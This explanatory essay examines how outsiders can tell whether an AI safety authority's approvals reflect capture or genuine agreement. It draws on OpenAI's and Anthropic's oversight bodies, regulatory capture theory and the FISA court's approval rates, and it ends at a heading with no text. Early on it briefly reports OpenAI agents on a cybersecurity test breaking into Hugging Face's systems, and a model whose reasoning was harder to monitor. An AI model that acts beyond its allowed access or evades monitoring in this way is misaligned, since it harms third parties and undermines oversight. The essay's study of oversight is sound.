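# How outsiders can tell captured assent from genuine agreement in an AI safety authority's decisions

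## What a safety authority decides and what outsiders can see

A safety authority is a body inside or attached to an AI laboratory that can approve, set conditions on or halt the training, internal use or release of an AI system. It can be a committee of a company's board or a panel on which several governments have seats. Before it decides, the system's developers give it a proposal with test results and a description of the safeguards.

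Developers of the most capable systems, called frontier models, particularly need such a check because they do not fully know what they are making until they have made it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, that developers struggle to stop a deployed model from causing harm, and that models can spread quickly. Somebody therefore has to decide under considerable uncertainty, and the people who know the model best are often the people who most want to release it.

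### When it decides

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety authority would encounter a model in roughly the same order, first around its training, then before the laboratory's own staff use it, and then before customers get it.

The authority has the least evidence at the start of training, because the model does not exist yet. It has to judge from the model's predecessors and the plans for containing it. It may also have to stop a run already under way. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused part of its frontier training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger reinforcement learning runs (in which a model learns by trial and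 reward) for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

A model with strong hacking skills can do damage even when it is used only inside the laboratory. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI added a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as intended before employees may use it (*Safety overview*, 2026). Outsiders are less likely to hear about a decision on internal use than about any other, because no product appears and no launch date slips in public.

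Release is the decision that everybody sees. It can also be partial. For example, OpenAI released Astra broadly but planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

### Why a laboratory would accept one

One reason a company would accept a body that can stop its products is that companies know how they behave under pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that other high-risk industries separate the people who assess a risk from the people who decide whether to take it, so that commercial pressure does not override safety. Schuett writes that most listed companies already follow a version of this. Some staff run the business and are responsible for its risks, specialists help and challenge them, and internal auditors, who are independent of senior management, report directly to the board.

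California's SB-53 also gives large frontier developers a reason to have someone check that they keep their written safety commitments. It requires them to publish a safety framework, a document that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework.

A joint laboratory run by several states would have a further reason to set up a safety authority. Each state pays for the work and has grounds to fear that another will rush through a model that suits its own army or industry, or block one that does not. None of them would accept a rival's officials as the only judge of what is safe. The obvious solution is a common authority on which each state has a seat, though its members would then answer to the same governments that fund the laboratory. Both corporate and international authorities are open to capture, meaning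 a lasting shift in an authority's decisions away from its mandate and towards the interest of a party it should judge independently.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The main existing case is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. It began as an advisory group, and one of its first tasks was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* announced that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stepped down from the committee that year.

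Accounts of the committee's power differ. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, which leaves unclear whether it can delay a release alone. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, described a panel that can halt releases. But Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases" until the company has met certain conditions, which is a weaker power than ordering them. The company's safety framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, makes leadership responsible for all final decisions and allows the board to reverse them where necessary.

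That arrangement matters to anyone who wants to count approvals, because if leadership decides and the board may reverse the decision, a release goes ahead unless somebody acts. Outsiders see the same launch whether the committee argued over the evidence for a week before agreeing or sat through a briefing and asked nothing.

The committee's information also comes largely from the company it oversees. Under the 2024 arrangement, the company's leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases, though it has regular contact with the safety and security teams. The committee approves the framework that contains the launch criteria. This power may be more useful than the power to delay a launch, because the committee exercises it before anyone has a financial stake in a particular model.

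In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised to raise capital more easily. Its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee now belongs to the Foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements to allow the change. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend all of the company's board meetings as an observer. He told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the powers the committee already had. The arrangement puts some distance between the committee and the business, but not much, because the Foundation holds a significant equity stake in the company and so gains when the company's value rises.

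Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he would join the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. But the OpenAI Foundation's announcement gives him a seat only on the Foundation's board and makes him a non-voting observer at the company. The Foundation also says that in his government job he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

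In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining the board neither endorses nor criticises the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

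By that standard, outsiders have very little on which to judge the committee itself. They do not know its halt rate, or even whether it is zero. In the November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever had to halt or mitigate a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Confidentiality may be justified to protect security details and trade secrets or to let members speak freely, but none of these reasons obviously justifies withholding a count of refusals.

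OpenAI publishes a lot about its models. *Path to Astra* describes the delays and paused training runs of August 2026, and the *Safety overview* gives seven points on Astra's safety, some of them unflattering, such as that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Neither document mentions the committee. The company writes that "we" delayed and "we" paused, so a reader cannot tell whether the committee ordered the delays, pressed for them, or learned of them in a briefing. When OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that September, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the public explanation (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

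Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff. He said the commitments behind it could be a very big deal or could be words on paper, and added, "I think we don't know which one of those we're in yet." The public evidence still doesn't seem to settle which they are.

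### Anthropic's Trust and the other frameworks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has an oversight body of a different kind. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust sits outside the board of directors. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the Trust receives the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, together with feedback from inside and outside the company, before a deployment goes ahead. Anthropic also consults it on changes to the policy. The final determination belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. On this description the Trust reads and advises. It has no stated power to refuse a particular model, so it falls short of a safety authority in the sense used here. (Anthropic brought out a new version of the policy while the study was under way, so the details may have moved.)

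These two companies are the better cases. Stelling and colleagues, from the organisation SaferAI, published their assessment in December 2025 and have revised it since. They took the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and scored each against 65 criteria, which they drew from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 18% overall and 20% on risk governance, where the range ran from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. The scores on independent oversight look like this:

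| Oversight function | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | three companies at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%, nine at 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind 10%, ten at 0% |
| Function that challenges management | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | Anthropic and Meta 25%, seven at 10% or less |
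| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | G42 and Anthropic 25%, two at 10%, seven at 0% |
| External audit | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50%, Cohere 25% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | none | all twelve at 0% |

Stelling and colleagues scored published documents, so a company that scored 0% may still have oversight. They note that a firm with few public commitments may have stronger internal processes than one with many. Similarly, OpenAI's 90% for its board committee reflects only what the framework provides on paper, not what the committee has done with it.

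Ten of the twelve companies scored 50% or more for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead or stop. So companies are much more willing to write down how they decide than who can overrule them.

### The decision record

An authority's decision record is everything its decisions leave behind, public or not: the submissions it received, the votes, the conditions it set, its reasons, the dates and the minutes. The table gives a rough guide to who sees each part. The column for the public follows the practice of OpenAI and Anthropic. The other two columns are assumptions about what a joint laboratory's founding agreement would plausibly let its member states see and what auditors with a broad mandate could read.

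| Part of the record | Public | Member states | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions: the proposal, test results, safeguards | a summary, usually a "system card" at launch | in full, through their own members | in full, if their mandate covers it |
| Votes | nothing | their own member's vote, probably the tally | the tally, if anyone recorded it |
| Conditions | only those that show in the product | all | all |
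| Reasons | the laboratory's reasons, not the authority's | the authority's, if it writes them down | the same |
| Dates | the launch | submission and decision | submission, decision and every revision |
| Minutes | nothing | perhaps an edited version | in full |

The public column contains less, and some of what it contains reflects the developer's view rather than the authority's. A system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards) shows why the developer thinks the model is safe enough. Outsiders can't see whether the authority found that persuasive, or whether two of its members thought the tests were poor.

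Auditors could in principle see nearly everything, but their brief may limit what they can judge. Anthropic commits to a review by an outside party about once a year, limited to whether the company followed its procedures. An auditor with that brief could read every page behind a bad approval and correctly report that the company had followed its procedures. Internal auditors have a wider brief but work for the company, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture them as well. OpenAI has also started to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company with some of the access its employees have. Their task, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, which is a different task from reading a committee's minutes.

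Some conversations that affect decisions are never recorded, so outsiders cannot see them. A team leader may learn privately from a member of the authority's staff that a proposal will not pass, and drop it. Or a minister may telephone a member of the authority the night before a vote. An observer would learn more from either conversation than from a year of minutes.

### Twenty-four approvals

In a hypothetical case, several states run a joint AI laboratory. Its safety authority has seven members, each from a different state, and a staff of 60. It makes 12 decisions a year about whether a training run may start, whether the laboratory's researchers may use a new model, and whether the member states may release it. The authority has approved all 24 proposals the laboratory has submitted over the past two years.

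A journalist who follows the laboratory, or a member of parliament in one of the seven states, knows that number and little else. The laboratory's director says the proposals were good because everyone who wrote them knew the standard and took care to meet it. A critic replies that seven people whose governments paid for the models were never going to refuse one. Both are explaining the same 24 approvals, which leaves open what the approvals show.

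## What separates captured assent from genuine agreement

The laboratory's director and the critic agree that the authority approved 24 proposals, but disagree about what it would have done with a dangerous one. Approval is genuine agreement if the authority gave it because the evidence met its standard, and would have refused otherwise. Approval is captured assent if the authority would have given it even on bad safety evidence because an interested party wanted it, such as the laboratory's management or a government that funds the laboratory.

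Both definitions depend on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Some approvals fit neither definition. For example, if an authority's members never opened the file, they would have approved bad evidence too, but out of carelessness and regardless of who wanted the approval.

A critic has to judge the evidence as it stood on the day of the decision. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) makes this point about American bank regulators before the crash. A bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad, he writes, because policies only change the odds, and a football team that gambles on a short play and fails may still have been right to try. Nor does a good outcome prove that a decision was good, since a laboratory could release a model on terrible evidence and nothing might go wrong. A "safe" proposal is therefore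 best understood as one that met the authority's standard, given what a competent reviewer could have known at the time.

### What the approvals leave out

An authority's discrimination, D, measures how well it tells safe proposals from unsafe ones:

D = P(approve | safe) − P(approve | unsafe)

D is the chance that the authority approves a safe proposal minus the chance that it approves an unsafe one. An authority that makes no mistakes has D = 1. One that approves everything has D = 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that tosses a coin, because neither's approval carries any information about the model.

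Outsiders at best see the approval rate, which mixes the two terms. If s is the share of submitted proposals that are safe, then:

approval rate = s × P(approve | safe) + (1 − s) × P(approve | unsafe)

They know the left-hand side and none of the three quantities on the right. Here are three hypothetical authorities, each of which approves 95 proposals out of 100:

| Authority | Safe proposals approved | Unsafe proposals approved | D |
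|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 1 |
| Inattentive | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 0 |
| Partisan | 45 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −0.1 |

The partisan authority does worse than a coin flip because it approves everything unsafe and rejects some of what is safe. All three approval rates are the same, so a news report that gave only those rates would not show this difference.

The joint laboratory's record has the same gap. If all 24 of its proposals were safe, the authority has never faced an unsafe one, and the second term could be anything from 0 to 1. Another 200 safe proposals wouldn't narrow that range. To estimate the second term, somebody has to find unsafe proposals and see what the authority did with them. Outsiders usually discover that a proposal was unsafe only when something goes wrong or another reviewer reads the file.

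D describes a run of decisions and captured assent is a single approval, so an authority can give some captured approvals and still have a respectable D. It might refuse anything plainly reckless but approve a merely bad proposal when a powerful sponsor backs it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a volume on American regulators, treat capture as a matter of degree for this reason. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a replacement agency.

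*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the volume, defines capture as strong when B − K − C < η, where B is the benefits of a regulation, K is its costs, C is the loss due to capture and η is the smallest net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. For a safety authority, one of the costs in K is false reassurance. A parliament that trusts the authority may decide that it needs no inspectors of its own, in which case an authority that catches a few bad proposals a year could still leave people less safe than they would be without it.

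### Poor review without capture

A low D can have innocent causes, so it does not show capture. The members may not understand the tests. The staff may be too few to repeat them. With 12 decisions a year, a staff of 60 has about a month for each, which may not be enough to check a frontier model's results independently. Or the members may understand their own limits and defer in good faith to the laboratory's researchers, believing that they know better.

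Honest deference is hard to tell from capture because both favour industry. Moss and Carpenter describe a mathematical model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which regulators of a complex industry depend on its firms for specialised information. Regulation in the model favours industry even though the regulators are pursuing the public interest, and it may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of Moss and Carpenter's volume, objects that McCarty's results depend on two doubtful assumptions: that a regulator can learn the truth if it spends enough, and that firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The second looks especially weak for frontier AI, where, as Schuett observed, dangerous capabilities can arise without the developer noticing, so an authority that defers to a laboratory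 may be relying on people who don't know the dangers either.

For capture, the errors must also lean towards an interested party. One way to express the lean is to compare unsafe proposals that the party wants with unsafe proposals that it doesn't care about:

lean = P(approve | unsafe, party wants it) − P(approve | unsafe, party indifferent)

If the authority is merely overworked, this difference should be close to zero, since tired reviewers miss flaws in unpopular projects as well as popular ones. The difference is positive if the authority approves a minister's favourite model despite defects that led it to reject a less favoured one.

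Even a positive lean can arise without anyone pressuring the reviewers. A laboratory puts its best people on the projects it cares about most, and they write the most persuasive submissions. Reviewers who depend on those submissions will then make more mistakes in the laboratory's favour on those projects. Outsiders therefore need other evidence to distinguish this from capture.

### Carpenter's standard and Engstrom's objection

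Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the US Food and Drug Administration at length, has developed the most demanding answer. He and Moss define regulatory capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

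1. An account of the public interest that is "defeasible", meaning that others can contest it and could show it to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the special interest.
3. Action and intent by the special interest, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They write mainly about capture by industry, but they allow in a note for capture by other interests, such as labour unions or activists. The same logic could apply to a government with a seat on a safety authority.

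Most accusations of capture show only that the industry benefited. Carpenter and Moss argue that the benefit could instead come from bureaucratic drift, coincidence or mistakes, or be a byproduct of regulation that also served the public. Carpenter's chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) makes a similar criticism of statistical studies, which often find that decisions correlate with an industry's wishes but cannot show whether capture caused the correlation. A laboratory gains from nearly every approval it gets, including the ones it deserves, so the fact that the authority's 24 approvals all helped the laboratory is almost no evidence of capture.

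Documents that look damning can also be weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected capture. A leaked message in which a laboratory executive wrote that the safety authority "will come round" would deserve the same caution.

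Several famous cases have also turned out to support the capture theory less well on closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. But manufacturers, engineers and amateurs also opposed the expansion, and, as Wallach recounts, the broadcasters themselves were split.

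Some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took bribes and lavish gifts. Christopher Carrigan, who wrote the chapter on the agency, nonetheless doubts that capture explains its emphasis on producing energy, because voters and elected politicians had wanted that too. Similarly, if the states behind a joint laboratory use its founding agreement to instruct the safety authority to weigh safety against keeping up with competitors, an authority that approves risky models may just be following those instructions. The fault would then lie in the mandate, and replacing the authority's members would not fix it.

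Carpenter and Moss admit that their high standard of proof may lead people to miss real capture, but they accept this because they think false accusations are currently far more common. The closest they come to a fully proven case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business until the government abolished it, and even there they find the evidence of industry influence incomplete. Their standard works well for a historian with an archive but poorly for a parliament that has to decide next month whether to keep relying on the authority. A parliament can act on a suspicion, for example by demanding a second review, without proving anybody's intent.

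Engstrom argues in *Corralling Capture* that we can't say policy has moved away from the public interest unless we know what policy in the public interest would have looked like, and almost any policy can be defended as serving it. Suppose the authority approves a model that is good at finding software flaws. One delegate thinks this endangers every hospital with old computers, while another thinks hospitals will be safer once defenders can find the flaws first. Both are appealing to the public interest, and the facts available at the time may not show who is right.

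This objection applies less to a safety authority than to an ordinary regulator, because a safety authority usually has a written standard. Suppose the standard forbids releasing a model until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards. If the authority approves a model whose safeguards the testers broke, we can see that it departed from its mandate without first settling what the public interest is. But people write the standard and can loosen it, and Engstrom's objection applies in full when the authority raises the permitted level of risk. The laboratory will say that more is now known about the risk, and its critics will say that the laboratory got its way.

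Engstrom also argues that capture is a greater worry in decisions on individual cases than in rule-making, where American law requires agencies to give notice and hear from many sides. Case decisions often have only two possible outcomes, and fewer outsiders get a say in them. Approving a particular model is a decision of this kind.

### Public votes and private doubts

What the authority's members say in a meeting can differ from what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. This also misleads the people doing it. If four of seven delegates privately doubt a model and each hears the other six praise it, each of the four will probably conclude that she is the only doubter. The authority then unanimously approves a model that most of its members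 would have rejected in a secret ballot.

Some procedures make this easier. In *The Rule of Non-Opposition* (2014), the sociologist Philippe Urfalino describes groups that decide by the absence of objection. After someone makes a proposal, the chair waits and, if nobody speaks against it, treats the matter as settled. This is weaker than unanimity because participants don't have to prefer the proposal, only refrain from blocking it. International bodies have turned the practice into a written rule called the silence procedure, in which the chair circulates a draft that passes unless a member objects by a deadline. NATO relies on this procedure, and the UN General Assembly adopted a version with a deadline of at least 72 hours in 2020, when the pandemic kept diplomats from meeting.

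Sincere assent is usually genuine agreement and insincere assent is usually captured, but there are exceptions, including some of the most important cases. Assent is sincere if the member believes in her vote. Whether it is genuine or captured depends on whether she would have changed her vote had the evidence been bad.

### Five difficult cases

**The member who comes to share the laboratory's outlook.** Suppose a delegate has spent two years among the laboratory's researchers. She likes and admires them, and now sincerely believes that most warnings about their models are overblown. Kwak calls this influence cultural capture. In his account, regulators tend to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as higher in status, and people in their social networks.

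Much of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments that didn't involve regulators. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars" after a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game, even though the label was in effect random. In another, officers in training in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, though they had been randomly assigned to them. Kwak also describes a visit to a large bank by staff from a new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

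None of this proves that such feelings changed a regulator's decision. Kwak accepts that in most cases nobody can prove it, because there are always several explanations for a person's belief. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) he recalled that the hard part was telling cultural capture from plain ideology, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he fully conceded the problem. Engstrom goes further, saying cultural capture starts to resemble the marketplace of ideas, in which some ideas win and others lose. Wallach complains that one of the volume's studies cannot distinguish businesses that captured an agency from those that legitimately won the argument.

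The counterfactual helps here, at least in principle. If the delegate changed her mind because the warnings kept failing to come true, and she would still refuse a model whose tests went badly, then the laboratory persuaded her and her approvals are genuine agreement. If she now trusts whatever her friends tell her and discounts bad results because they come from outsiders, she would approve an unsafe model, and her assent is captured even though it is sincere. Under Carpenter's standard, it also matters whether the laboratory set out to win her over, which it might not have. Kwak thinks experiments that could separate the motives are unlikely to be practical with real regulators. A safety authority may be an exception, since somebody could plant a deliberately defective proposal to see whether she catches it.

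A minister phones his country's delegate and tells her to approve a model. She approves it, the evidence supports her decision, and the model turns out well. Her approval was genuine if she read the file and would have rejected a bad model despite the call. It was correct but still captured assent if she would have obeyed the minister whatever the file contained.

The public got the right decision only by luck, because she would also have approved an unsafe proposal if the minister had liked it. An investigator who found a record of the call would know about the attempt to influence her, but not whether it had worked. One who checked only whether the approval was correct would miss the problem.

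When delegates from two states agree to support each other's projects, neither has yielded to the laboratory, and both may think of the trade as ordinary diplomacy. But each has promised a vote before reading the evidence, so each would approve an unsafe proposal because an interested party wants it. Although intent is usually the hardest part of Carpenter's standard to establish, the bargain establishes it here if it comes to light.

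Two captured votes do not always make the authority's decision captured. Suppose two of the seven members trade votes and the authority decides by simple majority. If four or five of the other members favour the project, it passes without the traders' votes. If none or one does, it fails even with them. The trade decides the outcome only when two or three of the other five are in favour. Some bargains are also harmless, for example when one state accepts longer tests, another accepts tighter security, and both projects still have to meet the standard.

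Under a silence procedure, which counts silence as consent, members can leave the same record for different reasons. A member who read the file and found nothing wrong agreed. A member who was on holiday paid no attention, which is bad but isn't capture. A member who had doubts but did not want her country to stand alone misrepresented her view. Her silence was captured assent if fear of the laboratory or its sponsors would have kept her quiet about worse evidence too.

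The procedure can also strengthen review, because it gives every member a veto. Suppose each of seven members has an independent 30% chance of objecting to an unsafe proposal. The chance that nobody objects is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so the authority would stop most unsafe proposals even though each member would usually stay silent. If pressure cuts each member's chance of objecting to 5%, the chance that the proposal gets through rises to 0.95⁷, or about 70%. The veto's value therefore depends on how willing members are to object, and outsiders can't judge that from a record without objections.

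A delegate raises one safety concern after another about a safe model, and the authority refuses to approve it. Her concerns are a pretext, because her government wants time for its rival programme to catch up.

A block that a member state engineers for its own purposes is a form of capture, even though it involves no assent. Carpenter and Moss mention an early complaint from critics of regulation that firms use captured regulators to block competitors. Moss and Carpenter think that industry pressure to weaken regulation is now probably much more common in the United States, but an authority on which rival states hold seats could easily suffer from both. A block of this kind lowers P(approve | safe), which reduces D just as approving something dangerous would. It also makes the authority look tough, so anyone who takes refusals as proof of independence would give it credit for a captured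 decision.

### Influence that no vote records

Each of these cases involved a decision that outsiders could examine, but influence can also reach the people who prepare the evidence, before anybody votes. A recent American example concerns the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Christiano advises. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the Commerce Department and evaluates advanced AI models.

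In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) described a request that CAISSI officials report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials, who asked not to be named, told the AP about the request. By then CAISSI had lost two directors in a few months, including one the government fired within days of hiring him, and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared CAISSI might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

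A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. About six months before the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre.

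By Carpenter's standard, this falls well short of capture. It is defensible to say that the public interest lies in CAISSI testing models accurately and telling people what it finds, and CAISSI did stop publishing. But neither report identifies a finding that anyone altered, and the official explanation, coordination, is at least plausible. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence against the idea that the industry wanted it quiet. Weak testing could also be due to the centre's budget rather than industry influence, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

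The timing doesn't settle why the reports stopped either. Congress was already asking about the missing reports in August, but the Associated Press called the request for informal reporting recent, so the request may have come after the reports stopped. The invitation to the two White House officials dates from around April, so it probably came before the reports stopped, but that alone doesn't make it the cause.

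The suspicion is still reasonable, because an arrangement like this could change what an evaluator reports without leaving any decision to inspect. An official who knows who will read her draft first may soften it without being told to. In a joint laboratory, staff might remove the worst results from a report before the seven delegates receive it. Each delegate could read the report carefully, believe it, and vote as she would have voted under no pressure. The delegates would be responding to the evidence in front of them, but the authority would still approve an unsafe model because someone further up had wanted it approved.

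## Approval and halt rates

A critic of the joint laboratory's safety authority has one number to work with, an approval rate of 100%. The approval rate is the share of formally submitted proposals that the authority approves. To get from there to capture, the critic needs four premises:

1. The authority approves almost every proposal it receives.
2. Many of those proposals are unsafe.
3. An authority that was doing its job would refuse unsafe proposals, since it has no other way to deal with them.
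4. If the authority fails to refuse them, it fails because an interested party wants them approved.

Outsiders can usually check only premise 1. Premise 4 leaves out reviewers who are overworked, or who honestly defer to the laboratory's researchers. The history of a secret American court gives good reasons to doubt premises 2 and 3, though both look like common sense.

### The court that almost never refuses

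The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may spy on people they suspect of working for a foreign power. Its judges sit in secret and normally hear only from the government. Between 1979 and 2012 they received 33,900 requests and denied 11, an approval rate of 99.97%. Many journalists, scholars and members of Congress concluded that the court was a rubber stamp.

Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, replies that the requests were not a representative sample of the surveillance the government would like to carry out. Agencies submit only the requests they expect the court to approve, which produces a selection effect.

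An agency has little reason to apply for a warrant when it expects to lose. The Justice Department has complained that preparing requests takes scarce intelligence experts away from other work, and a government lawyer who brings a hopeless case embarrasses herself in front of judges she will meet again. In an ordinary lawsuit, two sides who can both foresee the result will usually settle, but an agency that wants a warrant has nobody to settle with, so it can only apply or go without.

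The agencies are also good at predicting the result, because filing 33,900 requests has taught them what the judges accept. But good predictions alone wouldn't produce a 99.97% approval rate. An agency that gave a request an 80% chance would probably still file it, and would lose one such request in five. Clarke thinks the court's habit of revealing its preliminary view explains the rest. A staff lawyer analyzes each application in writing, the judge on duty forms a preliminary view, and the staff lawyer passes that view on to the government before it files a final version. The government can then repair the request or drop it, so the court has nothing to refuse.

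If Clarke is right, other courts that hear only from the government should also approve almost every request, and they do. Between 1968 and 2012, judges approved 99.93% of 50,419 state and federal requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for searches that police could temporarily keep secret from the target. The rates are a little lower in proceedings where the other side can join later. Connecticut's courts approved 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases, and the US patent office approved 92% of requests to re-examine a patent.

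Clarke uses the same figures against two other explanations. James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, attributed its high approval rate to the low standard of proof the law sets. If that were the reason, judges would refuse more often when an agency has to prove more, as it does for a secret search, but they don't. Others blamed the Republican appointees who dominated the court, but the ordinary federal judges who approve wiretaps are politically much more mixed, and their approval rate is about the same.

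This comparison shows that the surveillance court is normal for its type, but not that it is good, because all these courts could be too lenient. Clarke accepts that this objection is credible. His argument also means that no one can defend the court by citing a high approval rate. If agencies knew that the judges would approve anything, they would file weaker requests and still get nearly all of them approved. A strict court and a lax one could therefore have the same approval rate and differ only in the quality of the requests they get. Clarke wants critics to examine what the court approves instead of how often it approves requests.

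The evidence also counts against Premise 3. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, reported that over three months in 2013 the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted, excluding typographical and minor technical corrections. So judges could get a poor request changed, and they did this far more often than they refused one. However, the figure combines changes to the information the government provided with changes to the powers it received, and a judge does more by narrowing a warrant than by asking for another paragraph of explanation.

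### The critics' answer

Clarke's argument depends on the government knowing which of its requests are weak and not submitting them. The strongest evidence against him is the FBI's 2016 and 2017 applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Four different judges approved the original application and three renewals without knowing about their weaknesses. The Justice Department's inspector general later found "so many basic and fundamental errors" in the applications, including omitted facts that pointed to Page's innocence.

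Chin notes in *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* that these errors would probably never have come to light without the political uproar around the investigation. Chin also thinks the comparison with ordinary wiretaps is imperfect. A defendant can usually challenge a criminal wiretap later, while the targets of foreign intelligence surveillance generally cannot. Clarke mentions this difference in a footnote, but it deserves more weight. An investigator who expects a defence lawyer to challenge her application has a strong reason to get the facts right. Without that threat, applications could be much worse even if the approval rate were the same.

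EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, a critical overview by a privacy group, reports that the inspector general reviewed 29 applications besides Page's and found that four lacked the file meant to document their factual claims. The court ordered the government to identify the cases and look for misstatements in them. In December 2019, it had already demanded a sworn account of how the government would make its applications accurate.

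EPIC also lists times when the court resisted. In 2011, for example, it ruled that one form of internet surveillance by the National Security Agency violated the Constitution. But the judges have made little use of the outside advisers Congress gave them in 2015 to provide another view. They had appointed one only 29 times by the end of 2023, and never for an application to monitor an individual.

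More recent statistics make the court look somewhat stricter. According to *Confirmed*, a post on the national security blog emptywheel, it denied 8 of 1,485 applications in full in 2016, while the courts that handle ordinary wiretaps denied 2 of 3,170. That made the secret court about eight times as likely to refuse. It also denied almost as many applications that year as in its first three decades. Some of that rise may come from a different way of counting, because 2016 was the first full year for which the courts themselves reported both sets of figures.

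In March 2026 James Boasberg, who once presided over the court, told a privacy conference that its judges require changes to about 20% of applications before approving them. The news service MLex (2026) reported his examples of questions a judge might ask, such as how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will use a computer. His figure is close to Walton's from 13 years earlier, which suggests that the court's questioning is a settled habit. But such questions help only if the answers are true, and in the Page case the judges' file left out what they most needed to know.

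### What 24 approvals are worth

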